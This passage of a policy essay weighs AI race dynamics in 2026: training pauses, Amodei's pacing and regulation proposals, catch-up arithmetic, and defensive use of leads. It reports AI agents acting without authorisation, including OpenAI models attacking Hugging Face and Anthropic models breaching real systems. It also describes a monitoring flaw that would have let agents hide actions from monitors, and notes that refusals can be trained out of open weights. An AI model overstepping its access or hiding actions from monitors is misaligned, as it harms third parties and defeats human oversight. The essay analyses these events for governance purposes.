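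Public incidents gave OpenAI other reasons to pause training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has to consider lawsuits, customers and regulators, and might have paused even if it had no concern about larger catastrophes. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI says its changes were not only a response to the Hugging Face attack. The law also matters, and OpenAI has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

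Amodei says no safety incident caused Anthropic's delay, which makes it a clearer example of voluntary restraint. But the company announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had raised $81.3 billion. Along with the announcement, it asked for laws that would slow its American competitors. Both facts make restraint easier than it would have been for a company short of money and acting alone, though neither shows that the concern is insincere.

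To measure how much competition reduces safety spending, we would need to know what the same developer would do with a longer lead. OpenAI's monitoring offers indirect evidence. Before the summer, the company monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring only after an accident, accepting an extra cost of about 20% while its rivals were still close behind, so competition had not made this spending unaffordable.

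### Attempts to slow down together

If every developer slows down equally, none loses its place. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up, and Bloomberg notes that OpenAI has also said pacing development would make sense. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions an open letter that employees of frontier developers wrote on the subject.

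Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because he thinks voluntary measures will not bind everyone. He proposes five principles. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. A speed limit would stop AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. The fifth principle concerns the pace of frontier development as a whole.

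Embedded evaluators address one of the main obstacles to any agreement, which is that competitors can't see whether the others are keeping it. In a pilot review at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One of them would have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

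The speed limit would be a waiting period before a new model could help develop future ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on any new model that advances the frontier, except in safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing a new model every 51 days on average. At that pace, a developer would often release its next model before it could use the previous one for research, so AI would contribute less to each new generation. This would weaken the feedback loop that could otherwise turn a short lead into a lasting one.

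OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News. The proposal shares Amodei's aim, but it would limit how intelligent systems become, whereas his waiting period slows their improvement. Such a limit would need a measure of intelligence that still worked above the human level, and existing benchmarks tend to stop being useful well before that.

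The main objection to slowing down is that followers in other countries would catch up. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead, which was CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that they start working at half speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The Chinese developers catch up after 16 months, in which the Americans have made eight months of progress, so the slowdown has added eight months for safety research. A complete stop would also add eight months, but the Chinese developers would catch up sooner. If the followers' speed doesn't change, a slowdown can't add more time than the original lead.

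In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) accepts this objection and concludes that an international agreement is needed. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slower development, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

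Amodei disagrees, and considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about how long safety research will take. A domestic slowdown could be enough if the research needs a few more months, but no measured lead is long enough for a decade of work.

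Another reply is that an American slowdown could also slow the followers. If Chinese developers owed half of their progress to American models, a complete American stop would halve their speed, and they would need 16 months to close an eight-month lead. The evidence on distillation suggests that they depend on American models less than this. Chip restrictions could slow them further, since Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to overseas data centres. But such restrictions may also make China less willing to sign an agreement, which is the other way to gain time.

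Some critics object to the regulator more than to the slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei had thought about how to align AI but not the officials who would control it. He also fears that the largest developers would shape the rules written for them and keep others out. Jackson, by contrast, gives OpenAI credit for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

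The speed at which capabilities spread affects how such a law should define its targets. A rule that applied only to companies at the frontier would miss a follower that reached the same dangerous capability four months later, after the frontier had moved. Regulating every model above a fixed level of capability would cover both, but the rule would gradually extend to smaller developers, who can least afford to comply.

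### Using the lead for defence

A developer with a lead can improve safety without slowing down if it gives defenders its best model before attackers have one as good. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users when it introduced the model in April 2026, but the model's advantage was brief. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack within weeks of Mythos Preview, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so by July, though much less reliably than the best American models. A developer that withholds a model therefore limits only its own contribution to the spread of a capability.

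OpenAI has tried to give defenders an advantage while selling its model to the public. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company therefore added stronger safeguards. In November it released a separate version for authorised security research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI trained this version to attack only targets a researcher has permission to test, and based part of its safety testing on the Hugging Face incident.

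There is less evidence about what defenders achieved in the time they had. Anthropic says it dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many web programs, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw.

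This example shows why a lead of a few months may be too short. After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to correct it, the developers have to release the new version, and users have to install it. These steps have to fit into the four to seven months by which AISI estimates that open-weight models lag on cyber tasks. The two AI companies have skilled engineers and early access to the best models, so their own repairs are weak evidence of how hospitals, small businesses and volunteers who maintain shared software would manage.

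### Do safeguards spread as quickly as capabilities?

Written safety policies have spread among developers about as quickly as GPT-4's level of capability did. Anthropic adopted the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. At least 20 months later, an edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that cites Anthropic's May 2025 version counted twelve developers with such policies. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and 20 months later 16 developers had models that ranked above it on Arena. But a policy is much easier to produce than a model, and having one doesn't guarantee good practice. OpenAI's framework had been in place for years when its models attacked Hugging Face.

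Practical lessons can pass between the leading developers within months. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI later barred internet access during frontier training, and Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that allowed it. These measures require no secret method, so a rival can adopt them as soon as it recognises the danger. The two companies may also have reached similar conclusions from their own incidents, as they often do in capability research.

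Followers can copy many precautions that apply during training, such as isolated computers and tests of a model's behaviour. Safeguards that apply during customer use are harder to carry over to open weights. In OpenAI's research environments, detectors check every token a monitored model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A developer can extend this monitoring to customers only if the model runs on computers it controls, because people who download the weights can run the model without any detectors.

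An open-weight developer can still release a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Z.ai seems to have done little of this training for cyberattacks, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's requests to develop one. Such training offers limited protection anyway, because users with the weights can train the refusals away.
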